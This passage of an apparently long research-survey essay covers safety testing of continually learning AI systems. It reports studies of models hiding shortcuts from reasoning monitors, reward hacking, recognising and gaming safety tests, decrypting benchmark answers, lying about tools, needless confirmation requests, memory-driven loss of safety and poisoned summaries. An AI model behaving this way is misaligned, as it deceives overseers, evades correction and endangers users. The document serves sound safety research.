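Training does not move weights at random, which limits what VISAGE can predict. Nikkumbh and colleagues applied two random changes to Tiny Aya Global, each as large as the change made by fine-tuning. The share of Korean answers the judge flagged changed by +0.3 and −0.3 percentage points, compared with +14.1 for the real update. A model can therefore stay safe under large weight changes in most directions, yet become unsafe after a small further change in the direction its training is moving it. Applying the real update at a quarter of its strength raised the flagged rate by 4.0 points. An experimenter could also apply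 an update at more than full strength, to see whether another similar update would cause safety to collapse.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. A heavily altered model may write nonsense, which counts as unsafe if the scorer checks only for refusal phrases but as safe if the judge checks for harmful content. VISAGE also requires access to the weights, and it does not measure harm from stored memories.

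### Testing beyond the trained domain

Training on one subject can change behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

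When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter, not just the code itself.

A refusal test would have missed most of the change, because the misaligned model complied with only about 4% of harmful requests, compared with about 65% for a model trained to comply. In another variant, the misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The version of the paper published in Nature in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

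Cheating can have similar effects during reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model that had read about ways to cheat on programming tasks became more misaligned on six tests once its training began to reward the cheating. In a smaller case, described earlier, Cursor's model learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid tool calls. A developer who finds similar behavior has reason to test the model's honesty and open-ended answers as well as its code.

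Tests also need to cover different languages. Hawkins and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B's responses to English requests barely changed after training in English. When they trained it on the same instructions in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A language can be affected even if it doesn't appear in the new data. Nikkumbh and colleagues removed all Korean examples from the training set, and the judge still flagged about 18% of the model's Korean answers. So if the pharmacy chain serves customers in three languages, it should test all three after every update, including updates that contain only English chats.

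### When training reaches the measure

A measure can improve because training has taught the model to hide the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could lower the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

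According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions during the run. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

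The run was small and not part of training any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Continual learners face this risk at every update, because a developer who sees a bad score will want to train the model to improve it. At least one measure of each behaviour should therefore play no part in training or in the choice of training method. Replayed safety examples can cause a milder form of the same problem. Nikkumbh and colleagues took their 47 refusals from the benchmark they later tested on. They used different prompts for the test, but their remedy may still work less well on other kinds of request.

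### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort all these measures. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may give the answers that evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*). Besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Constantin reported in June that the laboratory Neo Research had also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese models had shown almost none a few months earlier (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

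The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the score in the opposite direction.

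One test suggests how awareness could distort a trajectory. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the task part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
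| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell by 46 percentage points between the two versions when the line identified the task as a test, but by only 23 points without the line. These results are tentative and come from one task. The newer version still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with flaws that a model could exploit.

Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. Examiners linked this awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An experimenter can estimate this change by running each test in two forms, one realistic and one labelled as a test, and reporting the gap in scores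 at every checkpoint. If the labelled score improves while the realistic one does not, the model is probably learning to recognise tests rather than becoming safer.

Continual learners may also learn about the tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A system that stores memories could keep what it discovered for the next round of testing, so the experimenter should test a copy of each checkpoint and delete the copy afterwards. The experimenter also has to keep the test prompts and answers out of the data the system learns from.

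OpenAI found that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it produced requests to leave its outputs out of training. A continual learner that reasons this way might act differently when it predicts that an interaction will become training data. Experimenters can test for this by varying whether the prompt includes a statement that the conversation will be used for training.

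## Building a realistic stream of updates

Even a good set of measures can detect only the changes that the stream causes. In most published streams, researchers train the model on existing datasets one after another. A live product instead learns from its own users, sometimes several times a day, and each update changes what those users see and respond to next.

### How coding companies collect their data

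Cursor has described its process in the most detail. Its code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues train it with policy gradient, a method that requires outputs from the model being trained, so every update makes the existing data out of date. Cursor releases new checkpoints often because it has to release each one to collect more data.

The trained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected. But when a model stops making some kind of suggestion, it also stops getting feedback on it, so it has little chance to learn if stopping was a mistake.

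Cursor compared versions of Composer, its programming agent, by giving them to different users. The retrained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but neither number measures safety.

As described earlier, Composer also learned to game its reward through invalid tool calls and unnecessary questions. The questions would have sharply reduced its editing rate, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for failures that annoy users, but a customer who talks the pharmacy chain's chatbot into recommending a dangerous dose may be pleased with the answer and so not report it.

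With simulated users, no real user would be exposed to a bad update, but Cursor says users are much harder to simulate than computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. A simulated stream may therefore teach a model habits it would not learn from real users.

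Updates can also include changes engineers make by hand. Engineers at Cognition, another coding company, realised that their agent had no efficient way to look up definitions in code. They added tools to the product and the training setup, then retrained the model. A stream that varies only the training data leaves out updates of this kind.

### Six choices in designing a stream

*Continual Learning in Transition* traces the usual benchmark design to a few old assumptions, including that learning happens before release and uses data from an outside source. The table compares that design with a live product.

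| Choice | Usual benchmark | Live product | Possible bias in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and spacing of updates | One to eight large updates | Up to several small updates a day | Misses slow losses, but may exaggerate the loss per update |
| Task order | One task at a time | A changing mixture of tasks | Probably exaggerates forgetting |
| Source of feedback | Correct answers from a dataset | Clicks, ratings and complaints | Hides any pressure to please users |
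| Filtering | Clean data, so no filter | Filters that make mistakes | Hides the harm that gets through |
| Share of safety data | None, or roughly 5% to 10% | Whatever the developer can afford | Protection may be weaker at a smaller share |
| The model's influence on later data | None | Its answers become training data | Hides losses that feed on themselves |

A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year, compared with eight in TRACE. If each update raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.01 percentage points, the rate would rise by 17.5 points in a year but only 0.08 points after eight updates, which is too little for any practical test to detect. However, each TRACE update makes up to seven passes over 5,000 examples, so it may raise the rate far more than one of Cursor's updates does. An experimenter can separate the effect of more updates from the effect of more training by dividing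 the same data into eight large updates in one run and 80 small ones in another.

A model trained on one task at a time gets no practice on the others and can keep using the last task's answer format, as probably happened with TRACE's science questions. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* interleaves its tasks to imitate work without clear boundaries. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes two benchmarks ordered by date, one that releases news and another that arranges software problems into a sequence for each code repository. Shuffling such a stream would make it unrealistic, so the experimenter should vary the starting month instead.

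Feedback in benchmarks also tends to be too accurate. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays with 934 questions and gives the agent its last answer's score after each round. Real customers often rate a pleasant answer above a correct one. A realistic stream needs feedback with the same errors. Experimenters can estimate these errors by having experts grade a sample of chats that customers have already rated.

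Filters miss some dangerous chats and remove some good ones. If 500 of 100,000 weekly chats contain dangerous advice and the filter catches 95% of them, 25 get through. A filter that removes every chat about overdoses would catch more, but it would also remove the chats in which the bot handled the subject well. So the experimenter should keep the rejected chats and read a sample of them.

The share of safety data should also be realistic. The 500 safety examples that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed were 9% of each task's mixture, but would be only 0.5% of a week's training on 100,000 chats. Their result is evidence about a 9% share, so a company that plans to use a smaller share should test that share.

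### When the model's answers become its training data

Suppose the pharmacy's bot complies with 10% of borderline requests for medicines. Customers approve of 90% of the answers that comply and 20% of the refusals. Each week the company trains the bot to match the mixture of answers that customers approved of. If p is the current rate of compliance, next week's rate is

0.9p / [0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)]

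Compliance rises from 10% to 33% after one update, 69% after two and 91% after three. An experimenter who instead trains every week on a fixed log of the original bot's chats would miss most of this loss of safety, because the mixture is always the same and compliance stays at 33%.

A fixed log may both hide the effect of the feedback loop and exaggerate ordinary forgetting. Its answers come from an older model, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. Where possible, an experiment should include both a fixed log and a stream in which each checkpoint generates the next round of chats.

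### Lessons that carry over between tasks

TRACE's eight tasks can show whether new training interferes with old behaviour. But because the tasks are largely unrelated, bad behaviour learned in one has few chances to spread to the others.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls how tasks are related. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. Its naive streams do not guarantee this. The paper uses both kinds of stream to compare agents that learn through stored memories, on programming, research and language tasks. The naive streams barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional streams showed clearer differences in how well agents learned. When tasks were unrelated, memory often helped little and sometimes worsened performance.

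AgentCL measures how much earlier experience helps on later tasks. Its abstract mentions no safety measure, but the design would suit a safety test well. An experimenter could give the pharmacy's bot a week of complaints in which generous refunds earn high ratings, then a week of requests to return opened medicines, where the same generosity is dangerous. A second run would replace the complaints with unrelated delivery questions. If the bot approves the returns only in the first run, the lesson about refunds has carried over.

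Agents may be prone to this sort of mistake. *Continual Learning Bench*, whose tasks share a hidden structure for the agent to discover, found that agents often overfit to what they have just observed.

### A little character training before each release

Character training aims to give a model stable traits and values. An earlier post in the same sequence as *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests that a system whose weights change during use could receive a little character training every day, just before redeployment. The post cites Jackson and colleagues (2026) for a similar protocol, which seems to be Cursor's retraining cycle. Cursor's account does not mention character training, so the idea is still an untested proposal.

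To test daily character training, the experimenter should save and test the model each day after it learns from users but before the character training, as well as testing the released checkpoints. The released checkpoints aren't enough on their own because each has just been corrected. If the intermediate checkpoints get steadily worse, the character training is hiding a growing problem and may eventually fail to keep up. A fair control would replace the character training with the same number of training steps on ordinary replay of refusals. Both runs also need tests of behaviour that neither the refusals nor the character training covers.

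### Experience stored as text

*angles of attack for continual learning safety* favors stored notes over changes in the weights, because people can read the notes, edit them and undo a bad update. A filter can check the lesson the agent wrote down, but nobody can reliably predict from a chat what a model will learn from training on it.

Storing memories as text does not make them fully transparent. According to the post, transparency also depends on whether people can see how the system finds a relevant memory, whether they can detach the memory from the model, and whether the model reasons about the memory in words before using it. For example, an agent could keep readable notes but choose among them using a search that nobody understands.

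The post expects future systems to learn through both text and weight changes. In one text-based method, a second model reads examples of the agent's answers with their rewards, then writes a better system prompt. This method does not yet perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights, so the post suggests using it for the updates that matter most to safety.

If an agent has already drawn a general lesson from a misleading chat, deleting the chat leaves the lesson in the agent's memory. To remove both, an experimenter can record which older notes each new note draws on, delete the bad note and every note that traces back to it, and then check that behaviour has returned to normal.

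Text is also easy to copy. A shared memory file can spread mistakes as well as goals, and anyone who copies the file gets the learned behaviour without needing the weights. Measuring the spread between instances requires more than one instance in the stream, so an experimenter could run ten with a shared memory, let one learn a bad lesson, and count how many others act on it after each round.

### Agents that lost safety through memory

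*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary experience could make an agent less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software bugs for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

| | Refused | Wrote working harmful code |
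|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies from three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With strategies and a warning to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

With the strategies, a quarter of the answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so refusals fell by more than twice as much as successful attacks rose. The weights never changed, and deleting the strategies would restore the original agent. A useful extra control would be to fill the prompt with the same amount of neutral text, to check how much of the effect comes from the strategies.

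A second experiment gave seven models invented histories of past actions and customer ratings in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one of the 40 cases, a medical agent with such a history told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the models behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8%. The same kind of warning lowered it to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories to reward bad shortcuts, these rates show how strongly a misleading history can influence a model but give little evidence of how often such histories arise.

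Shao and colleagues also let a customer service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it with ten questions after every tenth conversation. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60 and then collapsed. Between conversations 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds please customers. With only ten questions, each answer moves the score by ten points, and it would take many repeated runs to learn how often such collapses happen. But the example suggests that experimenters should test memory-based learners after unusual events, such as a high rating for breaking a rule, as well as at fixed intervals.

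Changing the weights produced a more gradual decline. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained for 200 steps on programming tasks they had set themselves, and their safety scores drifted down throughout, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Later safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

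An agent can become less safe even when its weights and memory stay the same. Shao and colleagues let an agent rearrange its own sequence of steps to improve its programming scores. The highest-scoring version wrote three answers and tended to choose the most detailed one, even when the request was harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

### Rules lost when context is compressed

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Compaction happens within a single session and doesn't change the model's weights, but it can make an agent unsafe if the summary leaves out a rule.

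*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, does some unrelated work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. Each model did every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it.

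Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing private data, which models have learned in training. A test made up of standard harmful requests could therefore miss most of the problem. The pharmacy's instruction to refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist is the kind of rule a model could stop following.

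Further tests with the model GLM-5.1 support Chen's explanation. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it could read the full history, so length alone was not the cause. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the summariser is therefore an update that needs its own safety test.

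Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so 30% is not an estimate for a typical product. As the limit on their length fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations reached 78% after four successive compactions. A simple remedy, at least for rules that the developer can write down, is to keep them outside the summary and reinsert them after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

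Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on tasks that last for hours. One benchmark asks an agent to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. The models varied widely, from 0.5 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This variation could explain part of the rise if the models that leave out more rules also produce more of the late summaries.

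Task scores gave little indication that rules had been lost. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, scores barely depended on how early compaction began. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. Lost rules do not always explain bad behaviour, though, since the agents that cheated in these runs had started doing so before the first compaction.

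Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 19% of these instructions. They omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the agents then ignored the missing instructions. In an earlier benchmark, COMPINT, only about 17% of users' constraints survived, but it used mostly open-weight models and simulated the compaction. Experimenters should therefore measure the loss in the actual product instead of relying on a published rate.

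### Ordinary drift and deliberate poisoning

All the losses described so far can happen without an attacker. In poisoning, someone plants material in the training data or memory to cause harm. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites several studies of poisoned memories. The two problems need separate streams, because an ordinary stream estimates how often a system goes wrong in normal use, while a poisoned one measures how much damage an attacker with a given level of access can do.

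A sample of normal traffic is a poor test of defences against poisoning. If one chat in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any. Adding enough malicious chats to test those defences would make the stream useless for estimating ordinary drift.

Success on an ordinary stream does not predict success on a poisoned one. In Chen's experiment, GLM-5.1 broke no rules after ordinary compaction but broke them in 22% of runs when a document was written to make the summary leave the rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 19% of runs after ordinary compaction and in none under the same attack. When Chen tried several versions of the attack on the company rules and kept the most effective, Claude's rate reached 65%. A report on poisoning should therefore state how many attacks the testers tried. Alssum and colleagues found a similar pattern in training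 methods, with A-GEM doing about as well as DER on clean data but worse on poisoned data.

The two streams can share the same ordinary chats. In the poisoned stream, the experimenter also plants malicious entries at recorded times. Some are planted together and others are spread over many weeks, because a filter that examines each chat separately may miss an attack divided among many chats. Any extra loss of safety in the poisoned stream, beyond the usual variation between runs, is then due to the planted entries.

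## Simulating a long deployment

Even a realistic stream takes a system through only one history. If each customer of the pharmacy chain had a personal copy of the chatbot with its own memory, the copies would start to differ within days, and no one could test every copy after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose simulating many histories before release and using them to forecast the real ones. OpenAI has built a forecasting method and checked it against real use, but only for models that do not keep learning.

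### From many trajectories to a forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues want to track a system's behavioural profile, which covers what it can do and what it tends to do, such as refusing requests or telling the truth. The profile leaves out individual facts the system has memorised, such as a password, and the tools it can use, so these need separate checks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start many copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed environment where their actions cannot affect real users.
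2. Take each copy through a long series of sessions. The evaluators can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose what to do next.
3. Give feedback after each round, and let the copy learn in the same way as the real product.
4. At regular intervals, switch learning off, measure the copy's profile, and switch learning on again.
5. Train a second model on the results to predict how a system's profile will change.

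For step 5, one training example might combine a copy's state after update 20, its interactions during the next ten updates, and its measured profile after update 30. Given the state of a live system, the predictor could estimate the chance that refusals will fall below a threshold. It should also give the uncertainty of its estimate and flag inputs that look like deliberate manipulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues have not run the full procedure, but they cite one working example, which predicts how a model's behaviour shifts within a conversation as evidence accumulates.

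The simulated histories are useful even without a predictor. If 2% of realistic histories end badly, a test with 100 copies has an 87% chance of including at least one. If all 100 end well, the true rate could still be about 3%, by the rule used earlier for harmful prompts. Random histories are less informative about attackers, who will look for the rare sequence of inputs that does damage. Pacchiardi and colleagues would rely more on the predictor against attackers, using it to warn when inputs are pushing a live system toward dangerous behavior.

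### Small differences and separate end states

A predictor works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, they do not. A small difference δ₀ grows after t updates to roughly

δₜ = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Suppose the difference between a simulated chatbot and the real one doubles every five updates. A difference of 0.1% would reach 10% after 33 updates. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 17 updates.

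Even if a long deployment is chaotic, evaluators might be able to forecast what share of copies will go wrong without knowing which ones. Meteorologists similarly cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they know roughly how many wet days to expect. Such a forecast could be enough to decide whether to release a system, but it would not identify which copy to stop.

The other obstacle, raised earlier, is that a system may settle into any of several attractors. Stored memories could easily produce them. If a chatbot writes early notes in favor of caution, it will retrieve them, act cautiously and write more like them. Another copy might receive a high rating for bending a rule in its first week and build up the opposite habit. If all the simulated customers are polite at first, every copy may become cautious, and adding more copies would not reveal the other attractors.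 The experimenter should therefore vary the early experiences and start some copies with bad histories to see whether they recover.

One pair of copies that drift apart is enough to demonstrate chaos, but, as with hidden attractors, no number of copies that stay close together can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues think both obstacles are plausible in language models, but how common they are is an open empirical question.

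They suggest that developers design systems whose behaviour is easier to forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states z and z′ closer together when they receive the same input:

d(F(z), F(z′)) ≤ c · d(z, z′), with c < 1

F is the update and d is the distance between two states. If c is 0.9, only 12% of an initial difference remains after 20 updates. Contraction would remove both obstacles for copies with the same experiences, but it would also gradually erase the effect of the starting point, including the original safety training. A contractive learner would stay safe only if the updates kept training it to be safe, for example through replay.

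Developers could also choose what drives the system to explore. Curiosity would take it to states that a test might otherwise miss, but would make small differences matter more. A drive to avoid surprises would make its behaviour more stable, but might trap it in a bad state. Developers could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the predictor's confidence drops. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend trying their procedure on today's systems first, to learn which of these measures are needed. They acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore the advice.

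They also answer several objections:

- **Perhaps no general-purpose learner can avoid these obstacles.** They accept that this is possible, and say that only experiments can settle it.
- **Testers already cannot cover every agent that users build around a model.** They agree, and see tests of trajectories as part of the solution.
- **Output filters may be enough.** Filters will still catch clearly harmful text, but may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late.
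- **Developers already fine-tune models before release to see what they could become.** The aim is similar, but these tests ignore what a particular deployed system has experienced.
- **Evaluators could test after every update, as researchers do with simpler learners.** That works for a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

The last reply does not apply to every product. If the pharmacy chain trains one shared model each week, it can test every checkpoint before release. Forecasts matter most when each user's copy learns separately or when updates come too fast to test thoroughly.

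### How OpenAI forecasts a model's behaviour

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the model being considered for release write the next answer.

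An automated audit then searches the answers for new kinds of misconduct. For each kind they decide to track, the researchers write fixed instructions for an AI judge and use it to measure how often the misconduct occurs. These rates are the forecasts. After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the forecasts were.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. The table gives some GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 answers.

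| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21.

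### How much better than simpler forecasts

OpenAI already had a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers nine kinds of prohibited content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

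Two details qualify the gap of 12 to 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave any unsafe answers, so the prompts could not show a change. Also, only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts fixed in advance. Deployment Simulation got all four of those right, and the hard prompts got two.

An even simpler forecast is that the rate of each behaviour will not change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method, Deployment Simulation, would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support this (p = 0.66). Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is encouraging for catching large changes, but a developer cannot know before release which behaviours will change that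 much.

Each update to a continual learner is small, so the forecast of no change will be even harder to beat over a single update. A fair test would compare forecasts over 20 or 50 updates.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve the simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

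Misconduct rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in service, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A one-week rise in misconduct by a model that learns during deployment therefore does not prove that learning caused it. Running a frozen copy of the reference model on the same conversations would help to distinguish the effects of learning from other causes.

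### Rare behaviour, tools and public data

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misconduct takes more examples. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

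The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This was the only new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the period, so it is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch. The simulations largely avoided evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

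Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other outside systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, in a study based on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

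OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol, another OpenAI model.

Outside researchers do not have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly identified which would behave better. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat did much worse on behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools, where errors were about 37 times larger. WildChat's conversations are also short, and about two-thirds of those in the sample had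 at most two user messages.

### Adding learning to the simulation

Deployment Simulation forecasts the behaviour of one fixed model. The candidate model writes a single answer, which does not affect its weights, its memory or the next conversation. The check on GPT-5.4 used conversations from the second and third weeks after release. A product on Cursor's five-hour update cycle would go through about 67 checkpoints in those two weeks, and the forecast would not describe any of them.

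A simulation that includes learning first needs users who react to the model. A customer's next message in a log responds to the old model's answer and may make no sense after a new one, so a simulated customer has to write the replies instead. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their model did not learn from its users. When a model does learn from them, their reactions shape its next update, and small errors can build up.

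In the earlier example of a chatbot trained on approved answers, each update multiplies the odds of compliance by the approval rate for complying divided by the approval rate for refusing. Suppose real customers approve of 66% of answers that comply with a borderline request and 60% of refusals, a ratio of 1.1. If simulated customers approve of compliance slightly too often, at 72%, and still approve of 60% of refusals, the ratio is 1.2. After 20 updates, compliance that starts at 1% would reach 6% with real customers but 28% in the simulation. Experimenters should therefore compare the simulated customers' ratings with real ratings of the same answers before trusting a long run.

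Memory has to accumulate too, which requires a series of linked sessions for each customer. OpenAI removed account identifiers to protect privacy, which also makes it harder to link a person's conversations. A company could instead replace each identifier with a random code, though linked conversations can still reveal who someone is. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets that cover several sessions and tool use.

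The simulated world must also preserve the effects of the bot's actions. If the bot cancels an order on Monday, the order should still be cancelled on Thursday. Inconsistencies could teach the bot false lessons or reveal that it is in a simulation. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test, even in real use.

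Finally, the developer's filters, training method and release gate have to run after each round, as they would in the product. The experimenter can then use Deployment Simulation as the test during each pause. A copy of the current checkpoint responds to real conversations kept out of the learning stream, and the experimenter measures the rate of each kind of misconduct at that point.

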